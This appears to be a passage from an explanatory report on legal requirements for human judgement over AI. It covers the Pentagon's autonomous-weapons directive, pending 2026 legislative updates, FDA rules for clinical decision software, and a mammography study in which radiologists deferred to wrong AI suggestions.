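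The 2023 directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each strike. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, and "human judgment" is a better term than "human in the loop", which wrongly implies continuous oversight that even conventional weapons lack. Missiles in flight do lack that oversight, but a commander's judgment before launch can't correct a mistake that a classifier makes afterward.

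The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. These weapons must also perform adequately "under realistic conditions", according to the department. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the approval requirement, as are supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against attacks too fast or numerous for people to handle unaided.

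The directive applies only to weapons, so software that just recommends targets could fall outside it, even if officers approve nearly everything it recommends. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

The rules are also changing. CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, so a newer version may have replaced the 2023 wording. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished work on a draft defence bill that would write the requirement for appropriate human judgement into law, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

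The rules for medical AI depend partly on whether a doctor can check the output. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 exempts some software from regulation as a medical device if it supports a health professional's decision and lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on this exemption and said it would not enforce device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

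Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, so the lung classifier would need the FDA's authorisation. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes to a device, so the manufacturer can update a model within agreed limits without a new application. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024.

The exemption depends on whether a doctor can review a recommendation, not on whether the doctor does. The radiologists in the mammography experiment could examine every image themselves, but when the suggestion was wrong, they still gave the wrong rating most of the time.
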